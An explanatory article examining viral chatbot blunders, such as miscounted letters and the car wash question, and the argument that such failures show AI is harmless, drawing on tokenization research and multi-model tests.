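# Viral AI failures on trivial tasks as evidence that AI is not dangerous

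## The viral failures and the argument built on them

Viral AI failures are mistakes that chatbots make on tasks most people find trivial, and that users then share online. For example, a chatbot miscounts the letters in a common word or recommends glue as a pizza ingredient. Most people share these mistakes because they are funny. Some also conclude that a machine this inept cannot be the danger to humanity that a growing number of researchers, company heads and officials have warned about. This argument from trivial failure has circulated since the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. People make it in newspaper columns, political blogs and many comment threads, sometimes in earnest and sometimes as a joke.

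### Terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are products that contain language models, and one product can contain several. For example, ChatGPT may use one model to answer typed questions and another to talk aloud on a phone, so we can't tell from "ChatGPT got it wrong" which model failed.

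A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that a language model takes in or produces as one unit. Tokenization splits text into these chunks before the model processes it, so the model does not receive a word as a sequence of letters. Most explanations of why models miscount letters start with tokenization.

In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This takes longer and costs the company more, so chatbots usually default to a faster mode, often with a smaller model or little reasoning. The same product may get a question wrong in its default mode and right in reasoning mode, and viral screenshots seldom make clear which mode was on.

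A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. In a comment on the 2024 post *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader described asking ChatGPT for the first woman to climb Aoraki/Mount Cook in New Zealand. ChatGPT gave the name Lucy Greenish and an exact date in January 1910. The first woman to climb the mountain was Freda du Faur. Greenish was the country's first registered woman architect.

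A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. A model can have a dangerous capability without being able to cause the harm alone, if it supplies something that a malicious person lacks.

### The best-known failures

- May 2024, glue on pizza: Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, suggested glue to keep the cheese on, a tip that came from an old joke on the forum Reddit, as Sarkar (2025) recounts in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*.
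- August 2024, "strawberry": ChatGPT counted two r's and kept to two after the user had spelled the word out, in an exchange from the magazine Inc that Language Log reprinted.
- August 2025, "blueberry": days after OpenAI released its model GPT-5, users posted conversations in which ChatGPT, running that model, counted three b's where there are two.
- February 2026, the car wash question: asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking, according to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.
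- 27 May 2026, "Google": AI Overviews found two p's in the company's own name, a post on X that went viral by the next day, when Exame's *Por que a IA do Google não consegue soletrar 'Google'* (2026) came out.
- 13 September 2026, "Seventeen": the comedian Husk posted a video of ChatGPT losing its way in the word's four e's, which reached a wider public through The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (2026).

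There are many more examples. In the same week as the glue answer, AI Overviews recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on a satirical article from The Onion. Other spelling errors were reported alongside the "Google" one. Shrivastava, in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*, lists "journadism" for journalism and "Trpum" for the president's surname, and Financial Express' *Why Google's AI cannot spell 'Google'* adds the claim that "Gemini" has two t's. The car wash question circulated in several versions. The car wash is 40 metres away in MotorBiscuit's *The Viral 'Car Wash Test' is Exposing a Hilarious Blind Spot* and 50 in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a research paper in which Gemini and DeepSeek (a Chinese model) both advise walking, which would leave the car at home.

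Sarkar separates procedural failures, such as miscounted letters, from contextual ones, such as the glue answer. He traces the procedural failures to limits in how the software handles text at a fine grain. In the glue case, the system passed on a joke without recognising it as one. The car wash question came after his essay and doesn't fit either category well, since it doesn't involve counting letters or recognising satire. The models based their answers on the short distance and overlooked the purpose of the trip.

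Husk's videos make up much of the genre. He mostly tests ChatGPT's voice mode. In a clip that spread in the spring of 2026, he asked it to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds. It gave a time of more than ten minutes, then defended that answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, watched the clip on a podcast and called it a "known issue" that might take another year to fix. In *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, Landymore quotes him as saying that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. That July OpenAI released a new voice model, GPT-Live-1. Within a day Husk had asked it how many e's "seventeen" contains, and it answered two. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* covers the exchange and adds that GPT-Live-1 also stumbled on "strawberry", a question most models now answer correctly, either through real ability or because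 companies have trained them on a well-known failure.

Nobody in these exchanges needed the answer. Sarkar's main point is that a person who asks how many rocks to eat already knows, and wants a wrong answer to talk about. Google similarly said in May 2024 that practically no one had searched for the rock question before the screenshots spread. The failures thus come largely from people looking for them, and audiences engage with what they find. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) puts the average engagement rate (likes, comments and shares divided by followers) below 1% for Instagram accounts of Husk's size, while his posts consistently pass 10%.

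### The argument in use

The argument appeared within nine days of ChatGPT's release. On 9 December 2022, the British online magazine Spiked published *We need to calm down about artificial intelligence* (2022), which made fun of the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose for relaying the idea that chatbots might bring mass unemployment. The article asked how a program could be "risibly stupid" and still good enough to make people redundant, and suggested that reporters had suspended their scepticism. It was about jobs rather than catastrophe, but it already invited readers to choose between the visible stupidity of chatbots and the grand claims made about them.

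On 19 July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, went on BBC radio to defend the company's decision to let anyone download its new language model, Llama 2. *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he said warnings of existential threat concerned models that did not yet exist, and that Meta's own fell far short of those and were in many ways "quite stupid". According to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*, he also dismissed as "complete hyperbole" the computer scientist Wendy Hall's comparison between releasing such a model and handing people a template for a nuclear bomb.

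Clegg based his remark on how the models work, describing them as enormous text databases that guess the next word. He shared the low opinion of AI behind the argument from trivial failure and reached the same conclusion, but he did not cite a particular blunder. His remark concerned the models of July 2023 and left open what later ones might do.

The most detailed newspaper example is *Relax, humans! Here's why I find ChatGPT reassuringly stupid*, an undated column for Britain's *Independent* by Jonathan Margolis, who has written about technology for more than thirty years. It must date from the autumn of 2025 or the following winter, since it treats a book published that September as recent. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Margolis was watching a football match when a commentator said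 that a defender had covered every blade of grass. He asked ChatGPT how many blades there are on a pitch, and after a screenful of calculations it answered 140 billion.

Margolis became suspicious when his brother guessed a few hundred million, so he asked ChatGPT's competitors how many blades of grass a pitch has. Claude estimated 3 to 5 billion, DeepSeek 2 billion, Google's AI 900 million to over 2 billion, xAI's Grok 1.3 billion and Perplexity about 250 million. On a second try, ChatGPT lowered its estimate to between 150 and 500 million. Margolis then multiplied a turf supplier's figure of up to 200,000 blades per square metre by a pitch's area of 7,140 to 10,800 square metres, which gives 1.4 to 2.1 billion.

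By Margolis's own figures, ChatGPT's first answer was roughly 65 to 100 times too high. The other chatbots did better than his column suggests. DeepSeek's answer falls inside his range, Google's overlaps it and Grok's is just below it. His brother's guess, the human benchmark, was several times too low, about as far off as ChatGPT's second attempt. Margolis names products but not model versions or settings, so it is unclear whether the 140 billion figure came from a fast default.

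Margolis is half joking, as the title announces, and suggests that an AI bent on taking over would probably make a mess of it just as people do. But he is serious when he calls the systems "scavenger technologies" that know nothing and recombine what others have written. He concludes that he won't believe the doom scenario until ChatGPT stops contradicting itself about grass. He also retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then the solar system into them. Margolis offers it as a case of stupidity defeating itself. Bostrom's machine, though, is foolish only in its goal and extremely capable of achieving it, and no one in the story survives.

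*Those 'Scary' AI Models Are Still Only Slop* (2026), a post on the political blog Moon of Alabama, makes the argument seriously. On 24 April 2026 the blogger asked the AI system built into the search engine DuckDuckGo how many p's there are in "strawberry", and it correctly answered that there are none. He then asked about e's, and it listed the letters of the word and wrongly answered none again. The post then discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced that month and withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking, a decision that had alarmed central banks and governments. The post calls the warning a "scare story". It claims that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the model to the public and needed investors' money, so it presented a shortage as caution.

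The miscounted letter is only part of that post's argument. The author also claims that errors of this kind are mathematically proven and cannot be corrected in any language model. He cites evidence about Mythos itself, including security researchers who doubted Anthropic's count of the flaws it had found, and a caveat by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about the weak defences of its practice networks. Whether that evidence is right does not depend on whether DuckDuckGo's assistant can count the letters in "strawberry". The test was run on a free search assistant, in a setting the post does not identify, while the warning concerned a different model that the author could not have tried.

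A commenter called What the Duck objected that, by the same logic, anyone who has ever misremembered something would be unfit for any task, when in practice people make lists and check each other's work. The commenter also pointed out that the blogger's screenshot gave "strawberry" two r's, a second error that the blogger had missed.

The "Seventeen" video of September 2026 had the most lighthearted reception of all, and the one closest to the bare argument that such failures show AI is not dangerous. The Poke, a British humour site, contrasted the video with recent reports that AI might wipe out humankind within a decade. It saw a "glimmer of hope", and its headline suggested that the apocalypse "might take a while". Husk's own caption called the word AI's "thermal exhaust port", after the small opening that the heroes of *Star Wars* use to blow up the Death Star. The replies The Poke collected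 were also jokes, but several treated AI as a threat. One reader predicted that AIs would come for Husk as soon as they had bodies, and another assured any AI model reading the thread that he did not know the man.

The same site had drawn the opposite lesson from a similar clip five months earlier. When Husk got ChatGPT to put an X in "December", The Poke's *This video of ChatGPT insisting that 'December' is spelt with X* (2026) warned against placing too much trust in AI. Replies under the video included the usual sarcasm about being replaced at work. The car wash question also prompted relief about employment. MotorBiscuit, a motoring site, said many people had concluded that machines would not take all their jobs after all.

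It is hard to say how many of the people who laugh at these failures believe the inference. Sarkar quotes "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!" as a typical use of them. He thinks high-profile blunders may undermine more serious concerns about AI, but he also expects most people to tell a viral moment from an account of what the technology can do. Axios was less charitable to the audience. Its writer accepted that the failures in Husk's videos are real but objected that viewers draw "the broadest possible conclusion from the narrowest possible failure". The writer meant the conclusion that AI is useless, and worried that employees would refuse to adopt it. Much of the commentary treats uselessness and harmlessness as the same thing.

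### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets the reasoning out in steps. Doing so gives something like this:

1. The model failed a task that people find easy.
2. Whoever fails an easy task will also fail harder ones.
3. Causing a catastrophe is harder than the task the model failed.
4. So the model cannot cause a catastrophe.

Someone who accepts the first three lines can hardly reject the fourth, so the argument depends on what the lines mean and whether they are true.

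Line 1 is usually an accurate report of what happened, but it is easy to read too much into it. A failed attempt shows that the model got the question wrong on that occasion, in that setting, with that wording. In September 2024, a Language Log reader asked Gemini to count the r's in "strawberry". The displayed reply counted two, but one of the alternative drafts for the same question had the correct count. When he ran it again, every draft was wrong. Margolis got two answers from ChatGPT that differed by a factor of several hundred. The argument depends on something close to the claim that the model cannot do the task, which is different from the claim that it failed.

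Line 2 is the ordering premise, which assumes that whoever fails an easy task will also fail harder ones. People almost never state it, because it is close to common sense when applied to humans. Someone who cannot count to three, for example, could not work as an accountant. The premise supposes that tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty and that the scale is the same for people and language models. A pocket calculator shows that this is not true of machines in general, since it does long division better than any person but cannot read a shopping list. A defender of the premise can reply that calculators do only one thing, while language models are general-purpose systems whose abilities ought to be correlated more as a person's are. Whether they are has to be settled by measurement.

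Line 3 looks the most secure, because bringing down a power grid is harder for a person than spelling "seventeen", but it is weaker if "causing" includes helping. A model that explains one difficult step to a competent criminal has not carried out the attack, but the attack may still depend on that explanation. The line also assumes that causing a catastrophe takes skill. Some harms happen because a system in a responsible position does its job badly, and for those harms the viral failure would be a symptom of the problem.

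### Four versions of the argument

People can mean different things by posting the same screenshot, and a reply to one meaning may not address the others.

Clegg's claim is the narrowest. It is that a particular model is too weak today to do serious damage, and it does not cover next year's models. To establish this from a trivial failure, one would have to show that the model really lacks the ability in question, which means it keeps failing in reasoning mode, with tools such as code execution, over repeated attempts, and when the person asking wants it to succeed. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for trying to bring out a model's best performance, and a comedian who wants the wrong answer is doing the opposite. One would also have to show that the harm requires the missing ability, and that the model that failed is the one people are worried about, which was not so in the Moon of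 Alabama case.

A more ambitious version of the argument treats the failures as evidence of a flaw in any system built by predicting text, however large it grows. Margolis argues this way when he writes of scavenger technologies, as does Moon of Alabama when it writes of faults that nobody can correct. For the argument to work, the failures must come from the method itself and not from a choice that engineers can change, such as how the text is split into tokens, which model answers by default, or whether the voice model has a timer. Later models of the same kind must also keep failing, either on these tasks or on others with the same root cause. And the flaw must matter as much for hacking or weapons work as it does for spelling. Someone who accepts all this could still think that AI may become dangerous. Financial Express, for example, follows the "Google" story with the view of Yann LeCun,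 a pioneer of the field, that AI needs "world models", systems that learn how the world works and not only how text continues. On that view, the argument would show that language models are not dangerous, but it would not apply to whatever replaces them.

A separate complaint is that a model may sometimes do remarkable things but isn't reliable enough to carry out a dangerous plan. If a plan takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the whole plan succeeds about 8% of the time. But this is reassuring only if the error rate in letter-counting carries over to the steps of an attack, and if neither a human accomplice nor the model corrects mistakes. Failed attempts would also have to set the attacker back or expose him, because someone who can quietly try the same plan twenty times at 8% has about a four in five chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone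 making this argument also has to answer the point The Poke drew from "December", that a system people rely on while it makes things up is itself a hazard.

The last version is more about the companies' credibility than about the machines. It holds that companies sell a product that cannot count letters while telling governments that it threatens civilisation, so the second claim must be advertising. The blog Moon of Alabama argues this at length. The argument works only if the embarrassing product and the alarming one are the same, or nearly so, and if the company gains more from frightening people than from reassuring them. Commercial interest can point either way, since Clegg played down the danger the day after his employer put a model into general circulation. The warnings must also lack support from anyone outside the company, which is presumably why the blog goes on to dispute the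 government testers' findings. Even if all these conditions held, a company could exaggerate for money about a product that was in fact dangerous. The companies have mostly admitted the failures. Google told reporters in May 2026 that counting within words was a "known challenge", and Altman acknowledged the timer failure on a podcast. A company can consistently say that its voice assistant cannot time a run and that its strongest model can break into computer networks, provided each statement is true of the model it describes.

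## Miscounted letters and what tokenization explains

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews gave the number of p's in "Google" as two. Divya (2026), writing for the technology site Techlusive, collected similar answers (one "f" in "Google", one "o" in "Gmail", two m's in "Gemini") and attributed them to language models processing text in chunks rather than letters. As Divya relays it, Google called counting within words a "known challenge" and said it was working on a fix, but gave no cause.

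Divya is right about what the model receives, but it is less clear that this is why the model miscounts. Three research groups tested the explanation in late 2024 and disagreed. Later work suggests that there are two obstacles. One is tokenization, and the other is that a chatbot in a fast default setting has to give a number without a chance to count first.

### From the typed word to the answer

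A developer builds the tokenizer before training the model, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters and finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample of text. In English, an early pair might be "t" followed by "h". The algorithm adds "th" to its list of units, counts again, and may next join "th" to "e". It repeats this until the list, called the vocabulary, reaches the size the developer wants, which was about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 and more than 250,000 for Google's Gemma 3. Common words end up as one token, and rarer words are split into several.

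In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) explain why developers use tokens as a compromise between whole words and letters. With whole words, the model would have to choose among far too many units at every step, while with letters it would need many more steps to write the same sentence.

According to the same paper, the tokenizer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a paper about a modified model design, lists the same three pieces. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) instead treats "str" as the first token, without naming a tokenizer. The split depends on the tokenizer and on the text next to the word. Tokenizers often merge a space or a comma with the text beside it, so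 the word may split differently in the middle of a sentence.

The software then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary and uses that number to look up the token's vector in a table. This vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which training adjusts until they help to predict text. The vector for "berry" will come to reflect the words that tend to appear around it, such as "jam" or "fruit". The procedure doesn't record that the token has five letters or that two of them are r's. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model may not even have the information that a token contains letters, unless it can infer this from its training text.

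A model can learn, to some extent, which letters its tokens contain. People misspell words and spell them out, and related words split into tokens at different places, which gives the model some information about letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers recovered spellings from the token vectors themselves. A model processes its input in a series of stages called layers, and *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found that much of the letter knowledge forms only in the middle and upper ones.

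Models learn spelling from text slowly, however. In August 2024, a Language Log reader guessed that this is because anyone who has typed "strawberry" already knows how many r's it has, so hardly anyone asks in writing. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point more formally and tests its consequences. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 19 artificial text-editing tasks, 12 of which require access to letters, such as deleting every "r" from a sentence. The models learned the letter tasks late in training and then quite suddenly. With a vocabulary of about 8,000 four-letter tokens, a model with 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers) had not learned them after 750,000 training steps, while a model fifteen times larger needed 81,000. When the researchers added a small component that gave the 10-million-parameter model access to the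 letters in each token, it needed only 77,000 steps. Larger vocabularies delayed the learning further, so the problem may grow as developers adopt them.

That is good evidence that tokenization hides letters, though the tasks did not include counting and the models were tiny by commercial standards.

To produce an answer, the layers use the vectors for the whole question to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a likely one, such as the "2" in "there are 2 r's". Zhang and colleagues argue that this step is a separate source of error. Counting means updating a running total one item at a time, and a model with a fixed number of layers can make only so many updates before it has to produce the next token. If it writes out intermediate steps, each written total becomes part of the input for the next one, which removes the limit, at least in theory.

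### What happens when each letter is its own token

If tokenization were the only cause of miscounted letters, a model that received each letter separately should count well. Two groups tested this in October 2024 and got opposite results.

Zhang and colleagues had no access to the internals of commercial tokenizers, so they changed the formatting of the text instead. They generated random strings of two letters, such as a and b, and asked for the number of a's. When the string was plain, the tokenizer merged its letters into chunks of two to four. Putting spaces or commas between the letters still left each letter fused with its separator, but putting every letter in quotation marks, with commas between, made each letter a separate token. The researchers also varied whether the model answered directly or wrote down a running count, and they switched off tools so that it could not run a program.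 The table shows how often GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, counted the a's correctly in 1,000 strings of each kind.

| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, step by step | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces between letters | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas between letters | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
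| Each letter in quotation marks | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model worked step by step on the shorter strings, reformatting raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 96.8%, although the task had not changed. This is the strongest result in favour of the popular explanation. But separating the letters did little when the model had no room to count. When it answered directly on the longer strings, it was right only 7.9% of the time with every letter as a separate token, hardly better than with the plain string. On plain strings of more than 20 letters, writing out the steps lowered accuracy, presumably because the model was adding up wrong numbers.

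Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested only with written steps, showed a similar but smaller effect. On the longer strings it counted the a's correctly 50.6% of the time in plain text and 91.4% with commas.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested models on real words and argued against tokenization as the cause. They asked GPT-4o and eight smaller models that anyone can download how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words, along with three related questions about spelling and length. GPT-4o got 82.4% of the letter counts right, and the others got between 27.2% and 60.8%. The researchers then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. They also forced each word into single-letter tokens. Neither change helped, and some models got worse.

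Another reason for their doubt was a test in which they gave the models film reviews letter by letter and asked whether each review was positive or negative. Accuracy was only slightly lower than on normal text and far above random guessing, so the models could combine separate letters into words well enough to understand them.

Their counting test has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The letter in question occurred 1.22 times per word on average and always at least once, so the correct answer must have been "one" in at least 78% of cases. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten all eight open models and come within five points of GPT-4o. The models did poorly, but few of the words tested required them to add anything up. For example, Llama 3 found two a's in "confusable", which has only one, so the difficulty could hardly have been keeping a running total.

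Differences between the two studies' tests may explain their different conclusions. Zhang's strings were long and meaningless, with many repeats, so a model had to identify a lot of letters inside unfamiliar chunks. Xu and Ma's words averaged nine letters, and a model may have met their spellings in training. Single-letter tokens are also an unusual way to present a word, which may have hurt performance enough to cancel any gain. Further evidence against a single cause comes from models that read raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of using a fixed tokenizer. These models still struggle with letter tasks, according to the review of earlier work in *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026).

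### Which words go wrong

In December 2024, Fu and colleagues looked for a pattern in models' letter-counting errors. They gave eight models 10,000 words each and asked them to list every letter in each word with its count, without explanation. A word was scored as wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o did best, with errors in 17% of words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

The models were more likely to miscount letters in words with more repeated letters, but how common a word was made no difference. For GPT-4o, errors correlated much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.50, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one) than with the number of tokens (0.19). When a letter occurred two or three times, the models mostly undercounted it.

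The researchers then compared letters that occur twice inside one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. If the models failed because a token like "berry" hides its second r, the first group should have produced many more errors, but the error rates were similar. The models also rarely listed letters that were not in the word. Fu and colleagues concluded that models can identify letters but have trouble counting them, and that tokenization "does not play a fundamental role".

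That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. All eight models use tokens, and the study never changed how any word was split, so it can show which words are hard for models that use tokens but not how the same models would do without them. The format of the answer may also have helped. To list the letters of a word in order, a model more or less has to spell it, which gives it a good chance of identifying them correctly. The question "How many p's are in Google?" doesn't require spelling the word and, if anything, suggests that it contains some p's.

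The errors of May 2026 included a "p" in "Google" and an "o" in "Gmail", letters that do not occur in those words. Fu and colleagues rarely found this kind of mistake in 2024, and trouble with adding up repeated letters cannot explain it. Google has not said publicly which model or setting produced those answers, so any explanation is a guess, but I would first suspect a fast model that replied to a leading question without spelling out the word.

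Uzan and Pinter returned to the dispute in August 2025 with a much larger test, built from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. They asked seven models to answer with only a number. On the counting questions, their results resemble those of Fu and colleagues. Accuracy had almost no relation to the number of tokens in a word, but it had a clear relation to the true count. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, counted correctly 89.5% of the time.

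The results were different for questions about position. When asked where in a word a given letter last occurs, GPT-4o was right only 63.1% of the time, and the average across models was 32.4%. The length of the token containing the letter best predicted GPT-4o's failures on these questions. Tokenization therefore seems to matter a good deal for finding a letter, but much less for counting its occurrences in a short word. These findings are also correlations, and they cover only English.

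### What helps

Every group that let models write out their work found large gains. In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o came close to 100% on all four tasks once it reasoned before answering. Llama 3, which had counted two a's in "confusable", correctly counted one after it spelled the word out. Spelling out a word turns its tokens into single letters and gives the model somewhere to keep a count, which deals with both obstacles.

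Other remedies did less. Extra training in mathematics brought no clear improvement. Models trained for programming solved the counting tasks perfectly when the researchers asked them to write a short program, but miscounted when the researchers simply asked the question. Training Llama 3 on 10,000 worked examples of letter counting raised its score on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score for counting distinct letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. GPT-4o's score rose from 82.4% to 93.4% when the question was reworded to ask how often a letter "shows up" in the word, which is a reason not to read much into one screenshot.

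In January 2026, Hou and colleagues tested later models on tasks more practical than counting r's. In one, the model must produce the final text from a log of keystrokes that includes backspaces. GPT-4 scored 0% and GPT-5 scored 100%, but those models are more than two years apart and differ in many ways. DeepSeek's models are a better comparison. V3, which answers directly, scored 0%, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, scored 94%. R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer, compared with 21 for V3.

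Reasoning did not fix every failure. Two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason still scored 0% on the keystroke log. GPT-5 decoded and encoded ciphers without error only 40% of the time, though its answers were nearly right. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 38% on the ciphers with a high reasoning budget and 14% with a low one.

The newest model in that test, GPT-5, is now more than a year old. For ordinary chatbot use, there is only anecdotal evidence from around the same time. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025. By then the leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes after small changes, such as adding an extra r to the word. The paper describes these examples as a selection from a few deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they show that the weakness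 persisted but not how often it appeared.

### Perceiving and reasoning

A failure to perceive, in which the information needed for the answer never reaches the model in a usable form, differs from a failure to reason, in which the model has the information but draws the wrong conclusion from it. According to the popular explanation, miscounted letters are purely a failure to perceive.

In some well-known cases, the tokenizer had not hidden the information the model needed, because the letters or the correct answer were already written out. The comparison model in *State Stream Transformer (SST)* spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, said it saw one r, and then gave the total as two. In August 2024 the novelist John Scalzi described talking a chatbot into accepting that "strawberry" has three r's, in a post that Language Log reproduced. When he asked again in the same conversation, it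 went back to the wrong answer.

The short direct answers are harder to classify. GPT-4o mini had all 30 to 40 letters as separate tokens and failed because it had to name a total at once. People would fail too. Zhang and colleagues note that humans recognise only about one to three items at a glance and count larger quantities one by one. The failure reflects the requirement to answer at once more than poor logic.

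An optical illusion is a fair test of the distinction, because it makes competent people fail at something trivial. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads that point outward and the other in arrowheads that point inward. Most people judge the second line to be longer, even when they know about the trick. Falling for it is not evidence that a surveyor can't do geometry, since the error is in how he sees the lines and he gets the right answer with a ruler.

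Spelling out the word or running a short program helps a language model roughly as the ruler helps the surveyor. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. A surveyor who has learned about the illusion will use the ruler unprompted, while a chatbot in a fast setting may give its wrong count with full confidence. And a model that spells the word correctly but still miscounts is more like a surveyor who reads the ruler correctly and then writes down a different number, which would be a reason to worry about his other work.

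Counting letters looks easy to people but is hard for a system that never receives the letters. A miscount is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can do tasks that don't depend on letters, such as planning or writing software. This undermines the ordering premise of the argument from trivial failure, which assumes that counting letters sits near the bottom of a single scale of difficulty.

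Miscounting letters is better evidence about tasks that depend on exact characters, and there are more of these than the memes suggest. Hou and colleagues list text-based maps, aligned tables and masking card numbers, and they cite research showing that models do worse at arithmetic when the tokenizer packs several digits into one token. A sceptic could reasonably expect a model that miscounts r's to do badly at such tasks, some of which might matter to someone trying to do harm.

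One group of tasks in the same test asked for simple rewriting of biological sequences, such as giving the complementary strand for a piece of DNA, where one wrong letter makes the answer wrong. GPT-4 got 32% exactly right, GPT-5 got 97%, and o4-mini got 86% with a low reasoning budget and 98% with a high one. A short script does the same job without error, so the scores are no evidence of skill in biology. But they do show that models' trouble with letters offers little protection, since anyone who needs the right answer can switch on reasoning or let the model run a program.

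## Common-sense puzzles and the car wash question

The way language models receive text partly explains why they miscount letters, but not why they advise walking to the car wash, since that question doesn't depend on spelling. The best-known version begins "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and then asks whether to walk or drive.

The right answer depends on the unstated fact that the car has to be at the car wash. People fill this in without noticing. AI researchers have struggled to make machines do the same since at least 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which includes the difficulty of working out which unstated facts matter. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* suggests that training on billions of texts doesn't solve this because nobody writes articles about something as obvious as taking the car along to the car wash.

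### Where the question came from

Jo traces the question to a post by a user called Kévin on the social network Mastodon. He had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot, and all four said to walk. The post reached the programmers' forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments. But *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates the post to 15 February 2026, which is too late for it to be the origin. Reporters from Shenzhen News had already tried the question on several chatbots on 11 February, according to HK01's *1個問題玩死各大AI模型*, which credits the idea to an unnamed technology blogger.

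In the Shenzhen test, the Chinese chatbot Yuanbao recommended driving because the car had to be there, and Gemini 3 joked that anyone who walked would need to master washing cars from a distance. ChatGPT and Grok both said to walk, and Grok called driving almost the worst option. The HK01 article makes the same mistake. It faults models that recommended driving to save time, on the grounds that the walk takes one minute while driving means finding the keys, warming up the engine and parking.

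By 13 February the question had reached Taiwan and Europe. 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, describes a screenshot from X in which ChatGPT answered that the car might get dirty on the way. A Taiwanese influencer then got "walk" from ChatGPT and "drive" from Gemini, while some people replied that their own ChatGPT had answered correctly. The same day, a French user posted results from four chatbots and noted that the idea wasn't his. In an Instagram video with over two million views, described by Naaz in *Claude beats ChatGPT, Gemini with logical solution to real-life problem*, Claude answered "drive" and ChatGPT and Gemini answered "walk".

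Claude got the car wash question wrong in a Mastodon post and right in an Instagram post, while Gemini got it right in a post from Taiwan and wrong on Instagram. The posters asked each chatbot once or twice and mostly didn't say which model or mode they used, so we can't tell from their posts whether the models differed or the results were luck.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026), published on 19 February, describes a larger test. Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through a single gateway. He sent the 50-metre question to 53 models with each provider's default settings and no further instructions. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field.

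On a single call, 11 models chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok 4. Another 33, including GPT-5.2, never did, and the remaining 15 varied from run to run.

The repeated runs show that one screenshot is weak evidence of how a model usually answers. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, was right on the single call and then in five of ten repeat runs. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single call and then right in six of ten. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time, but on the bizarre grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

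Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Some of Wunderlich's results fit this. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, were never right. Grok 4.1 was right eight times with reasoning and never without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and small model, was right every time, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are newer than GPT-5 but were never right, possibly because the default settings that Wunderlich used don't give every model the same amount of reasoning.

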